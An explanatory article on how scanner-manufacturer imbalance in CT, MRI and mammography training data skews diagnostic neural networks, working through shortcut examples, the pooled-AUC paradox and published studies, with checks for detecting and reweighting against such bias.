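# Scanner-manufacturer imbalance in medical imaging datasets: how it skews predictions, and how to detect and correct it

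## How a scanner's make gets into an image and into a prediction

Scanner-manufacturer imbalance occurs when some manufacturers' machines supply too few of the images used to train diagnostic software, or supply a different mix of sick and healthy patients from the rest. Hospitals buy their scanners from a few companies, including GE, Siemens, Philips, Canon and (for breast X-rays) Hologic, and each company's machines give images a somewhat different look. The software is usually a neural network, a program with internal numbers that training adjusts until its outputs match the labels on the training images, such as "cancer" or "no cancer". Training can use any feature that improves the match, so a network can learn the look of the machine along with the look of the disease. It may then find disease too often or too rarely in a hospital with other machines, or with other patients on the same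 machines.

### How hardware and software shape an image

In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray tube circles the patient while detectors on the far side measure how much radiation gets through at each angle. A computer then reconstructs a cross-section of the body from those measurements. If few X-rays reach the detectors, because the dose is low or the patient is large, the pixel values vary at random, and this noise makes even a uniform object look grainy. Reconstruction applies a filter, called the kernel, that changes the grain. A smooth kernel leaves only coarse, blotchy noise but blurs edges, while a sharp one keeps edges crisp but leaves fine speckle. *Task‐based evaluation of axial and multiplanar reconstructions in computed tomography* tested Canon, GE and Siemens scanners and found that the kernel was the main influence on noise texture within a slice.

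Manufacturers write their own proprietary kernels and tune them to give pictures that radiologists find useful, according to *Quantitative Imaging features Improve Discrimination of Malignancy in Pulmonary nodules*. Some of the resulting difference comes from settings. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* describes physicists who scanned the same test object on a GE and a Siemens machine, at the same voltage and nearly the same slice thickness, and found close Siemens equivalents for GE's "Soft", "Standard", "Chest" and "Lung" kernels. Hospitals rarely match kernels this way. Prabsattroo, Phaorod and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols*, scanned one test object on Siemens, Philips and Neusoft machines at their Thai institution, using each machine's everyday settings. The Philips images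 had the most noise for brain, chest and abdomen, the Siemens images had the least for the brain, and the texture of the noise differed between all three machines. Because the study used only one scanner of each make, with different settings on each, its results describe those installations better than the manufacturers in general.

Scans from the same manufacturer's machines can also look different. Radiologists at a Texas cancer centre complained that scans from an updated machine looked different from those of the vendor's older machines, although the reconstruction algorithms had identical names. Einstein, Rong and colleagues (2019) set out to measure the difference in *Quantification and homogenization of image noise between two CT scanner models*.

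In digital mammography, the X-ray imaging of the breast, the manufacturer's software reduces noise, strengthens edges and adjusts contrast to produce the picture that a radiologist reads. Most AI products work on that processed picture, since hospitals seldom keep the raw one. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 UK machines and found seven models, each with between two and seven software versions in use at once. Siemens lets a clinic choose its dose level, and only about a third of the Siemens machines ran at the standard one; the rest ranged from 80% to 150% of it. Hologic had moved from a cellular to a linear design of anti-scatter grid, which absorbs stray X-rays that would blur the image, and both designs were in service. The five breast units with Fujifilm machines all had different processing settings.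 On one of those machines, a test object imaged twice, five months apart, had visibly higher contrast the second time, after an update to the software and its settings. The audit covered settings and a few sample pictures of test objects, so it shows how much variety a breast-screening model will meet, but not how much that variety reduces the model's accuracy.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves instead of X-rays, but the manufacturer's choices affect its images too. In *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025) scanned each of 20 healthy volunteers on six machines from GE, Philips and Siemens, matching the protocols as closely as the hardware allowed. For some brain measurements, one person's values varied as much between scanners as different people's values did on a single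 scanner, and occasionally more. This problem was smaller for structural images than for images of brain activity or water diffusion. *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models* showed that neural networks can identify the scanner's manufacturer from a brain image alone.

### What the file records about the machine

Hospitals store images in a format called DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), in which each file has a header of labelled fields. The header is the obvious place to look for a scanner's identity, but it may be incomplete. The equipment section of DICOM (2024) has fields for manufacturer, model name, serial number and software version. Only the manufacturer field is mandatory, and the encoding rules in DICOM (2026) allow it to be blank if the value is unknown. For CT images, DICOM (2026) also requires a tube voltage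 field, which may be blank under the same rule, and makes the kernel, tube current and dose index optional.

Processing settings are harder to find. Mackenzie and colleagues had to look in a different field for each mammography manufacturer, and the companies only partly document the contents of some of these fields, which are private. Hologic puts up to 145 entries into a single field. Some headers were incomplete, and they knew from experience that even complete headers can contain errors. An analyst can therefore usually sort a dataset by manufacturer, but often can't sort it by the processing version that changed the image.

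### Scores, thresholds and the measures built on them

A diagnostic model gives each image a score, often between 0 and 1, that should rise with the likelihood of disease. The software calls cases with scores above a threshold positive and the others negative. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that it calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. An operating point is a threshold together with the sensitivity and specificity it gives.

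Prevalence is the share of cases that have the disease. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, depends on it:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At 20% prevalence, software that calls everyone healthy is 80% accurate and finds no disease at all.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model could have an AUC of 1 on each of two scanners and still score everyone on one of them so high that a shared threshold flags all its healthy patients. Partly for this reason, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting AUC alongside a calibration plot, which compares predicted risks with observed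 ones. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the disease.

### Uneven coverage and scanner-label correlation

"Imbalance" often refers to two different problems. One is uneven coverage, where some manufacturers supply few or none of the training images. The other is scanner-label correlation, where disease is more common in the training images from one scanner than in those from another. Machine-learning researchers also distinguish these problems. In the terms of *Change is Hard* (2023), a make that is rare in training is a case of "attribute imbalance", one that is missing from training is a case of "attribute generalization", and one that is correlated with the diagnosis in training but not in use is a "spurious correlation".

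Suppose a training set has 950 scans from one manufacturer and 50 from another, with disease in a fifth of each. Recognising the make doesn't help a network predict the diagnosis. But the network has only 50 scans from which to learn how disease looks on the rarer machine, and nobody can tell in advance whether its errors there will be missed cases or false alarms.

In the opposite case, 1,000 training scans are split evenly between two scanners. Of the 500 scans from scanner A, 400 are from diseased patients, compared with 100 of the 500 from scanner B. A rule that uses only the scanner (A means diseased, B means healthy) gets 800 of the 1,000 right. A clinic then applies the rule to another 1,000 patients, 500 per scanner, with a prevalence of 20% on both.

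| Scans | Diseased | Healthy | Rule's answer | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, scanner A | 400 | 100 | all ill | 100 | 0 | 80% |
| Training, scanner B | 100 | 400 | all healthy | 0 | 100 | 80% |
| Clinic, scanner A | 100 | 400 | all ill | 400 | 0 | 20% |
| Clinic, scanner B | 100 | 400 | all healthy | 0 | 100 | 80% |

Overall accuracy, sensitivity and specificity all fall from 80% to 50%, and the AUC falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The rule had no diagnostic skill even on the training data, where its AUC within either scanner is 0.5, because it gives everyone scanned on the same machine the same score. The scanner is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, and that fails where the correlation is absent. Counting diseased and healthy scans separately for each manufacturer would have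 exposed the shortcut, but counting only the total scans per manufacturer would not. One remedy is to weight the scans to even out the diseased and healthy counts.

A real network would also use signs of disease in the image, which makes the damage subtler. In the training data, the odds of disease are 4 to 1 on scanner A and 1 to 4 on scanner B. Suppose a scan shows a faint shadow that is twice as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, the shadow doubles the odds, to 8 to 1 on A (a probability of 89%) and 1 to 2 on B (33%). A network that has learned both facts perfectly will output those probabilities, but in the clinic the correct probability is 33% on both scanners. With a 50% threshold, the network would classify a patient with this shadow as positive on A and a similar patient with the same shadow as negative on B.

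A correlation of this kind therefore skews errors towards false positives on the scanner that had more disease in training. Scanner B is unaffected in this version only because its training prevalence happened to equal the clinic's.

### Acquisition shift and prevalence shift

The patients changed between the training set and the clinic, but the machines made images exactly as before. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) distinguish changes in patients from changes in imaging. They write Y for the diagnosis, Z for the patient's true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and X for the image. When Y is a fact about the patient, such as a biopsy result, disease alters the anatomy and the scanner turns the anatomy into an image, so the causal order is Y → Z → X. Acquisition shift is a change in the last step, P(X|Z), where the same body gives a different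 image because the scanner, its settings or its processing differ. Prevalence shift is a change in P(Y), the share of patients who have the disease.

Differences in images and in patients can occur together. Castro and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a model trained on prostate cancer images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner, mostly of younger patients, and then used in clinics with ordinary 1.5-tesla scanners and a different spread of ages. The model may have learned that image quality predicts the risk of cancer.

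The scheme also depends on where the label comes from. If a radiologist produces it by looking at the image, the arrow runs from the image (X) to the label (Y), and resolution and contrast can affect the label. A difference in disease rates between two manufacturers might then come partly from how radiologists see their images.

The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that a light recalibration of the scores can often fix a prevalence shift, while an acquisition shift needs work on the images or on the model, and that the wrong repair can make things worse. (Their formal definition of prevalence shift holds the probability of disease given the image constant. That looks like a slip. What stays constant is how diseased and healthy scans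 look, and the probability has to move with prevalence, as it did from 89% to 33% on scanner A.)

The simplest form of the light repair, a single prevalence correction for all scans, fails when scanner and label are correlated in the training data. In the example, overall prevalence drops from 50% in training to 20% in the clinic, so the standard correction divides the predicted odds of disease by four for every patient. The same shadow then gets 67% on scanner A and 11% on scanner B, although the true probability is 33% on both. The error arises because the correction assumes that diseased scans as a group look the same in training and in the clinic, but 80% of them came from scanner A in training and only half do in the clinic. The correction has to be made separately for each scanner, which requires knowing the prevalence on each.

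A scanner change is difficult to distinguish from a change in prevalence using only a model's output, since a new scanner can raise or lower scores much as a change in prevalence would. It can also leave them nearly unchanged. Roschewitz and colleagues simulated scanner changes for a model that grades breast density by altering the mix of six machines in a set of US mammograms. With 250 examinations, a statistical test on the model's outputs detected only 25% of the changes, while tests on image features from trained networks detected at least 80%. When the researchers changed the prevalence instead, the test on outputs did clearly better.

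## Head CT: training on one manufacturer and testing on another

The effect of uneven coverage is easiest to see when only the scanner differs, which is rare in hospital archives. Biondetti, Gauriau and colleagues (2020), in *Name that manufacturer*, came close by adding artificial disease to real scans. They collected 782 head CT scans from two Boston hospitals, all made without contrast agent, an injected dye that brightens blood vessels. Half came from GE scanners and half from Siemens scanners, with several models of each, and the researchers chose the scans so that patients' age and sex were similar for both makes. They then drew a sphere, representing a tumour or a bleed, into half of the scans from each make, so the "disease" had a prevalence of 50% on both and every label was certain.

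### Telling GE from Siemens

Before adding any spheres, the researchers tested whether a small network with three blocks of filters could tell GE scans from Siemens scans. They showed it only three slices per scan, picked at random and stacked in random order so that it couldn't use the sequence of the anatomy. It identified the manufacturer correctly for 98% to 99% of the test scans, and all its errors were GE scans misclassified as Siemens.

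A much larger study gave almost the same figure. In *Extending TotalSegmentator*, Wasserthal, Cyriac and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 57,291 CT examinations from their hospital in Basel to estimate patients' weight and age and the scanner's make and settings. It identified the manufacturer correctly in about 99% of 501 test scans, even though the researchers had first resampled every scan to a coarse 2 mm grid, which removes much of the fine grain.

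It is less clear what such a network recognises. It could be the hardware, the manufacturer's software, the settings that local staff prefer, or even the patients, if one hospital owns mostly GE machines and another mostly Siemens. Patients can't be the whole explanation. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) reports scans of a body-like test object on 13 CT scanners at eight institutions, and scans from the same manufacturer's machines still resembled each other more than they resembled the others.

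Scanner settings probably explain much of the difference between manufacturers. In *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, Soliman (2026) used four simple measurements of noise and sharpness to tell soft-kernel from sharp-kernel reconstructions of the same patients, with an AUC of about 0.95. On a test object, the same measurements separated two reconstruction methods for which the DICOM header listed the same kernel. Soliman also found that switching from a soft to a sharp kernel changed the internal features of a lung-nodule detection network in nearly the same way for GE, Philips, Siemens and Toshiba, so a classifier trained to spot sharp kernels on three makes also worked on the fourth.

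A "Siemens look" in one archive may therefore come partly from a local habit of using a certain kernel, and that part would disappear if the habit changed. Biondetti and colleagues didn't report the kernels or how the two makes were split between the hospitals. Their 98% result shows that the GE and Siemens scans in their collection could be told apart, but not why.

### Spheres at three levels of difficulty

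CT measures density in Hounsfield units, where water is 0 and brain tissue is roughly 30 to 40. In the easy task, every sphere had a radius of 21 to 26 mm, golf-ball size or slightly larger, and a density of about 50 units. For the medium task, the researchers replaced 20% of the spheres with smaller ones (13 to 17 mm) of about 40 units, which barely stand out from the surrounding brain. For the hard task they replaced 35%, so about two thirds of the spheres were still large and fairly bright.

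Biondetti and colleagues trained networks of the same design on 276 GE scans, 276 Siemens scans, or all 552. They tested each network on 81 other scans from each manufacturer, 40 with a sphere and 41 without. For each combination of training set and difficulty, they averaged the results of the six best networks.

The spheres were added to the finished images, so they looked the same on both makes. A real tumour would be scanned and reconstructed with the same kernel as the rest of the head, so it would look somewhat different on each make. The experiment therefore measures how an unfamiliar background affects a network, but not how the scanner affects the appearance of the disease.

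### False alarms in one direction, missed spheres in the other

On the easy task, networks trained on Siemens scans did well on both makes. Networks trained on GE scans found every sphere in the Siemens scans, but their specificity fell from 97.9% on GE to 66.3% on Siemens. The harder tasks widened the gaps:

| Training scans | Test scans | Medium: sensitivity | Medium: specificity | Medium: AUC | Hard: sensitivity | Hard: specificity | Hard: AUC |
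|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE only | GE | 93.1% | 92.1% | 0.97 | 92.7% | 83.3% | 0.96 |
| GE only | Siemens | 91.5% | 47.9% | 0.83 | 89.4% | 45.8% | 0.78 |
| Siemens only | GE | 73.2% | 95.0% | 0.89 | 27.2% | 90.0% | 0.72 |
| Siemens only | Siemens | 67.9% | 88.3% | 0.84 | 42.7% | 88.3% | 0.77 |
| Both | GE | 82.5% | 90.8% | 0.91 | 61.0% | 77.5% | 0.80 |
| Both | Siemens | 77.6% | 85.4% | 0.86 | 59.4% | 75.4% | 0.76 |

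On the medium task, the GE-trained networks raised about 3 false alarms among the 41 healthy GE scans and about 21 among the 41 healthy Siemens scans. Their sensitivity hardly changed, so testing them on a few known Siemens cases of disease would not have revealed the problem.

The AUC column suggests that most of this was a problem with the threshold. The GE-trained networks had an AUC of 0.83 on the Siemens scans, compared with 0.84 for the Siemens-trained networks and 0.86 for the mixed ones. So the GE-trained networks ranked Siemens patients almost as well as the others did, but gave them scores that were too high as a group. A higher threshold for Siemens scans would have removed many of the false alarms without any retraining, though it would also have led to some missed spheres. On the easy task, however, the GE-trained networks also ranked Siemens patients somewhat worse (an AUC of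 0.92, against 0.97 for the Siemens-trained ones).

The Siemens-trained networks made the opposite error. On the hard task they found about 11 of the 40 spheres in the GE scans and 17 of the 40 in the Siemens scans. Faint spheres can't account for all the misses. If the test scans had the same mix as the whole set, 26 of the 40 spheres were large, so the networks missed at least 15 large spheres on GE. The easy-task networks found 93% of such spheres. Adding faint spheres to the Siemens training scans seems to have made the networks worse at learning to find spheres of every kind. Because these networks also did badly on Siemens scans, the change of manufacturer explains only the drop from 17 spheres to 11. On the medium task they did better on GE scans than on Siemens scans, which surprised the researchers. The Siemens scans in this collection may have been harder to read.

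Spheres were equally common on both makes, so neither skew comes from a scanner-label correlation. The naming test showed that networks could recognise the make, but doing so would not have helped them in the sphere tasks. The skews came from uneven coverage. Networks predicted too many positives after training on GE and too few after training on Siemens.

### Did balanced training do better?

Biondetti and colleagues concluded that networks trained on a balanced mix of GE and Siemens scans perform better than those trained on one manufacturer. That is roughly true of their segmentation task, outlining the brain inside the skull. They scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two outlines divided by the sum of their sizes, so 1 is perfect agreement. The mixed networks scored 0.986 on GE and 0.970 on Siemens, compared with 0.969 and 0.966 for GE-trained networks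 and 0.956 and 0.972 for Siemens-trained networks. Mixed training was clearly best on GE and practically tied for best on Siemens, but all the scores were high. The reference outlines came from the researchers' own automatic program, so the scores measure agreement with that program.

The conclusion also holds for the easy spheres. It fails on the hard ones, where the mixed networks had an AUC of 0.80 on GE and 0.76 on Siemens, while the GE-only networks had 0.96 on GE and 0.78 on Siemens. The mixed training set contained every scan the GE-only networks had trained on, plus 276 from Siemens, so a network could have matched the GE-only result on GE by ignoring the Siemens scans. The lower AUC therefore probably came from the training process. Biondetti and colleagues noticed that fewer networks converged (settled on a useful solution during training) as the tasks got harder, and that Siemens-only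 networks converged half as often as GE-only ones.

Balanced training did make the errors more even. On the hard task, the mixed networks' sensitivity and specificity each differed by only about two percentage points between makes, while the GE-only networks' specificity differed by 37 points. Which networks are preferable depends on prevalence, and the test set's 50% prevalence favours networks that call too many scans positive. At the hard-task rates, if 5% of 1,000 patients with Siemens scans had a lesion, the GE-only networks would find 45 of the 50 lesions and raise about 515 false alarms, while the mixed networks would find 30 and raise about 234.

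The way the researchers selected networks limits how far any of these comparisons can be trusted. They trained about 300 networks for the sphere tasks and reported on 54, chosen largely by their results on a validation set. For networks trained on one make, this set had only 34 scans, so chance partly determined which networks were chosen. For example, the Siemens-only networks' sensitivity on the hard task fell from 57.3% on the validation scans to 42.7% on the test scans, although both sets came from Siemens scanners. The reported averages mostly leave out the weaker networks, so a single training run would often do worse.

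The test set is also small. With 41 healthy scans, a specificity of 47.9% has a margin of error of about 15 points, and with 81 scans, an AUC of 0.80 has a margin of about 0.10. The GE-only networks' loss of specificity on Siemens scans is far too large to be chance. The difference between 0.76 and 0.78 on the Siemens scans is well within the margin of error.

Where the mixed networks did better, the reason may also be that they had twice as many scans, rather than that their scans were balanced between manufacturers. No run checked this by using 138 scans from each manufacturer.

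The experiment compared only three mixtures: all GE, all Siemens, and half of each. Real archives are more often something like 90 to 10, and developers need to know how many scans from the rarer make are enough. *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (Guo, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested networks that recognise kidney tumours and malignant lung nodules on CT, with between 10% and 50% of the training scans from the make used for testing. The share made little difference. But there was little room for improvement, since on these tasks a network trained entirely on other makes lost only 0.03 to 0.06 of AUC (the losses were larger on some MRI tasks). Guo and colleagues also measured only AUC, so their results would not reveal whether the networks had the same false-alarm problem as the GE-trained sphere networks.

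### Real diseases on head scans

Studies of real head scans find differences between manufacturers, but the causes are hard to establish. *Validation of a Deep Learning Tool in the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (McLouth, Elstrott and colleagues, 2021) used 814 scans to test a commercial program that detects bleeding in the skull. The program raised 3 false alarms among 30 Siemens scans without bleeding and 2 among 106 such GE scans. The difference is in the same direction as in the sphere experiment, but it rests on 3 patients. The program also missed 10 of 64 bleeds on Philips scanners and only 2 of 60 on Siemens. Because it missed only bleeds smaller than 5 ml, a larger share of small bleeds among the Philips patients could have produced that gap. Avicenna.AI, which makes the program, took part in the study.

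*Impact of Imaging Acquisition and Protocol Variability on Artificial Intelligence Model Performance* (Zhu, Ozkara and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison. It reanalysed 1,177 scans from five institutions, used in a 2019 competition in which four teams built models to read head CTs. The manufacturer was associated with accuracy in detecting bleeding and strokes caused by blocked vessels, but not in detecting mass effect, where a swelling or growth pushes the brain aside, or in judging whether a scan was normal for the patient's age. The choice of model mattered more than the scanner. Manufacturer and hospital overlapped so much that the researchers had to drop hospital from the analysis, so a hospital effect could look like a manufacturer effect.

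### Throat cancer: Toshiba and GE

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes many throat cancers. These have a different outlook from other throat cancers, so doctors test tumour tissue for the virus. Several groups have tried to predict the result from CT instead. *Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used scans of 1,453 patients from a public collection, with 1,029 patients scanned on Toshiba (now Canon) machines, 363 on GE and 61 on Philips. The model combined hand-defined measures of a tumour's shape and texture with features from networks trained to recognise actions in videos.

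The AUC was 0.785 on the Toshiba scans alone, 0.745 on the GE scans alone and 0.774 on all scans together. It rose to 0.791 after Chen and colleagues applied ComBat, a harmonisation method that shifts and rescales each feature so that its average and spread match across makes. They took these results as evidence of scanner bias and of the value of correcting it, but Toshiba had nearly three times as many scans as GE, so its better result may come from having more training data. The gain from ComBat could also be chance (p = 0.06). The gain was more convincing for a simpler model that used only the hand-defined measures, where the AUC rose from 0.724 to 0.748 (p < 0.01). They never trained on one make and tested on the other. When they tested the full model on 81 patients from a separate collection, its AUC was only 0.58, a far bigger drop than any difference between makes.

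An earlier study, *Prediction of Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Association of Oropharyngeal Cancer (OPC) Using Radiomics* (Reiazi, Arrowsmith and colleagues, 2021), did test models on scans from a different manufacturer. It used patients from the Toronto cancer centre that also supplied the public collection, 1,026 with Toshiba scans and 268 with GE scans. HPV was about equally common in both groups, at 62% and 68%, so as in the sphere experiment, knowing the manufacturer was little help in predicting the label. Models trained and tested on the same manufacturer had an AUC of 0.75 for Toshiba and 0.74 for GE. A Toshiba-trained model had an AUC of 0.70 on GE scans, and a GE-trained model had an AUC of 0.73 on Toshiba scans.

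These losses are small, and other numbers in the study give reason to doubt differences of that size. The Toshiba-trained model had an AUC of 0.79 on an equal mixture of Toshiba and GE scans, higher than its AUC on either make alone. A pooled AUC can exceed the AUC on each make if the make helps predict the label, but here it barely did, so sampling variation is the more likely explanation.

The manufacturer groups also differed in their use of contrast agent, which changes the brightness and texture of a tumour. All 371 patients who received it were in the Toshiba group. A later review, *Radiomic-Based Machine Learning Classifiers for HPV Status Prediction in Oropharyngeal Cancer*, nevertheless summarised the study as showing a scanner effect "even when acquisition parameters are identical".

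Reiazi and colleagues also tried removing the measurements that depend on the scanner. Of 1,874 texture and shape measurements, 53% differed significantly between Toshiba and GE scanners. Removing them lowered the mixed model's AUC from 0.74 to 0.73, so some of them probably carried information about the virus as well as the scanner.

Guo and colleagues found no loss in AUC on a similar HPV task. Their GE-trained network had an AUC of 0.75 on both makes, and their Toshiba-trained network had 0.73 on Toshiba and 0.74 on GE. Predicting HPV status from CT is difficult, and an AUC of 0.75 has less room to fall than one of 0.97. But both studies that trained on one make and tested on the other reported only AUC, so a Toshiba-trained model might still call far too many GE patients HPV-positive at a fixed threshold.

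## Mammograms from two countries: when pooled accuracy hides a shortcut

In the head CT experiment, disease was equally common on both makes of scanner, so recognising the make gave a network no advantage. Developers of breast-screening software rarely have such balanced data. Only about one screening exam in a hundred shows cancer, so they often add images from collections with a much higher share of cancers. Those images tend to come from other hospitals and machines, so an image's origin helps predict its label. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) trained a network on such a mixture and found that its AUC was higher on the mixture than on either part.

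### Cancer in 0.9% of one collection and 31.4% of the other

The US exams came from Washington University in St. Louis, and the UK exams came from OPTIMAM, a research database of images from the National Health Service. The US training set had 120,112 exams with 3,467 cancers, and the UK set had 16,693 exams with 5,655 cancers. The UK supplied 62% of the cancers but only 9% of the cancer-free exams. Both sets mixed screening exams with diagnostic exams, which doctors order to investigate a symptom or a suspicious finding. An exam counted as cancer if a biopsy found a malignancy within 12 months. Without a biopsy, it counted as cancer-free only after two years of follow-up in which radiologists saw nothing they judged suspicious, so the label depended partly on their readings.

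The network gave each image a score. Tsue and colleagues averaged the scores for each breast and used the higher of the two as the score for the exam. They then tested the network on screening exams of other women from the same two sources:

| Test set | Exams | Cancers | Prevalence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 11,593 | 102 | 0.9% | 0.838 |
| UK | 1,880 | 590 | 31.4% | 0.892 |
| Both together | 13,473 | 692 | 5.1% | 0.945 |

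The pooled figure in the bottom row makes the network look better than it was in either country. That figure means little here, because with these counts, a rule that ignored the breast tissue and scored every British exam above every American one would have a pooled AUC of 0.88 on this test set, despite an AUC of 0.5 within each country.

### Why the pooled AUC exceeds both parts

AUC compares a random diseased case with a random healthy one, and in a pooled test set the two can come from different sources. The pooled AUC is therefore an average over every possible pairing of sources a and b, including those where a and b are the same:

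pooled AUC = sum over all a and b of (a's share of positives) × (b's share of negatives) × (AUC of a's positives against b's negatives)

Kallus and Zhou (2019) give a general proof of the formula in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*. They wanted to compare how risk scores treat different groups of people, but the formula works equally well for scanners or hospitals.

In a hypothetical dataset, scanners A and B each supply half of the exams, and disease prevalence is 80% on A and 20% on B. On B, the network's scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with a mean of 0 for healthy patients and 1 for diseased patients. On A, the network adds 1 to everyone's score, so the means are 1 and 2. The difference between a diseased patient's score and a healthy patient's score has a standard deviation of √2, so the AUC for any pair of diseased and healthy groups is Φ(d/√2), where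 d is the distance between their means and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

| Diseased case | Healthy case | Share of pairs | Distance between means | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | Scanner A | 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% | 1 | 0.76 |
| Scanner B | Scanner B | 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% | 1 | 0.76 |
| Scanner A | Scanner B | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 2 | 0.92 |
| Scanner B | Scanner A | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 0 | 0.50 |

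The weighted average is 0.85, although the network scores no higher than 0.76 at separating diseased from healthy patients on either machine. Most pairs compare a diseased patient from A with a healthy one from B, and the extra point on A makes those pairs easy. The extra point hurts when the diseased patient comes from B and the healthy one from A, but such pairs are rare.

Tsue and colleagues call this the "AUC paradox". They derived a formula for its size in the case where both sources have the same AUC. If diseased scores lie a above healthy ones, and every score on A is raised by m, then

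pooled AUC − AUC within each source = w₁ × [Φ((a + m)/√2) − Φ(a/√2)] − w₂ × [Φ(a/√2) − Φ((a − m)/√2)]

where w₁ is the share of pairs with the diseased case from A and the healthy one from B, and w₂ is the share with the reverse. In the example this gives 0.64 × 0.16 − 0.04 × 0.26, or about 0.09. With m = 0 the difference disappears whatever the prevalences are, so inflation needs both a difference in prevalence and a shift in scores.

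A shift in scores without a difference in prevalence lowers the pooled AUC. If prevalence in the example were 50% on both scanners, each kind of pair would make up a quarter of the total and the pooled AUC would be 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 within each scanner. Janes, Longton and Pepe described this effect for diagnostic tests, using a simulated marker whose level depended on the study centre. When half the patients at each centre had the disease, the pooled curve understated how well the marker worked at either one. They recommend adjusting for any variable that affects the marker in healthy people. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that inconsistent rankings between groups can also lower a machine-learning model's overall AUC, even when the model does well in every group.

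The extra point on scanner A also skews the errors when both scanners share a threshold. If a clinic in the example calls every score above 1.5 positive, it finds 31% of the diseased patients on scanner B and raises false alarms for 7% of the healthy ones. On scanner A it finds 69% and raises false alarms for 31%.

The formula also accounts for the real figures. In the mammogram test set, 77% of the pairs combine a British exam with cancer and an American exam without it. The cross-country AUCs below, marked with an asterisk, are calculated from the AUC within each country, the pooled AUC and the gap between the two cross-country AUCs, all of which Tsue and colleagues report. The last column shows results for a network they retrained with equal numbers of exams from each country.

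| Cancer | Cancer-free exam | Share of pairs | AUC, original network | AUC, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | US | 76.7% | 0.98* | 0.93* |
| US | US | 13.3% | 0.838 | 0.861 |
| UK | UK | 8.6% | 0.892 | 0.918 |
| US | UK | 1.5% | 0.61* | 0.84* |
| All pairs | | 100% | 0.945 | 0.920 |

The original network had little ability to rank an American cancer above a British cancer-free exam. This barely affects the pooled figure, because such pairs make up only 1.5% of the total.

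### Four checks for a shortcut

A high pooled AUC is a warning, but it doesn't show which property of the images a network relied on. Tsue and colleagues used four checks that work for any recorded attribute, such as the country, the type of exam or the scanner.

The simplest check is to calculate prevalence for each value of the attribute. Prevalence among screening exams in the test set was 0.9% in the US and 31.4% in the UK, and the training set was similar. A difference like this makes a shortcut possible, but doesn't prove that the network uses it.

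The next check compares the network's scores between the two groups, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic. For every possible score, an analyst works out what share of each group scores below it. The KS statistic is the largest difference between those shares, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Cancers should be compared with cancers and cancer-free exams with cancer-free exams, since otherwise a difference in prevalence would produce a gap even if the network were perfect. In the example with scanners A and B, the KS statistic for healthy patients is 0.38. In the mammogram data, British exams scored higher than American ones among both the cancers and the cancer-free exams.

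One collection's higher scores could be legitimate, because "cancer-free" exams include benign lumps and a collection with more of them should score higher. The KS statistic doesn't show which group has the higher scores, so the analyst has to compare the averages.

The check most closely tied to the formula splits the test set in two. The bias-aligned subset contains cancers from the group with higher prevalence and cancer-free exams from the other group, so a network that uses the shortcut will do well on it. The bias-conflicting subset contains the remaining exams, on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The original network's AUC was 0.367 higher on the aligned subset (British cancers and American cancer-free exams) than on the conflicting one. In the two-scanner example, the gap is 0.42.

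Kallus and Zhou had proposed the same quantity as a measure of fairness. They showed why it matters using a score that predicts whether US defendants will commit another crime. The AUCs within each group were similar, at 0.74 for Black defendants and 0.70 for white defendants. Comparing only those would have missed the gap between the two cross-group AUCs, which were 0.60 and 0.81.

The last check is to predict the country itself. Tsue and colleagues trained a new network to tell British from American mammograms. Its AUC was 0.954, so the images contain information about the country. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the country from the 1,280 numbers that the cancer network computes just before its final score. This classifier's AUC was 0.872, so the cancer network had kept much of that information.

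A network can keep information in its features without using it in its predictions. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) caution in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* that features may reveal an attribute even when the training data are balanced, because some of the same information helps with the diagnosis. Tsue and colleagues also give no figure for a network that had never seen a cancer label, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.872 came from training on cancer. The gap between the aligned and conflicting subsets is the better evidence because it measures the scores the network gives.

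### What equal sampling changed

To break the link between country and cancer, Tsue and colleagues retrained the network while drawing cancers and cancer-free exams equally from the two sources, a simple form of reweighting. The gap between the aligned and conflicting subsets fell from 0.367 to 0.092, and the KS statistic also fell. The linear classifier's AUC for recovering the country dropped from 0.872 to 0.692.

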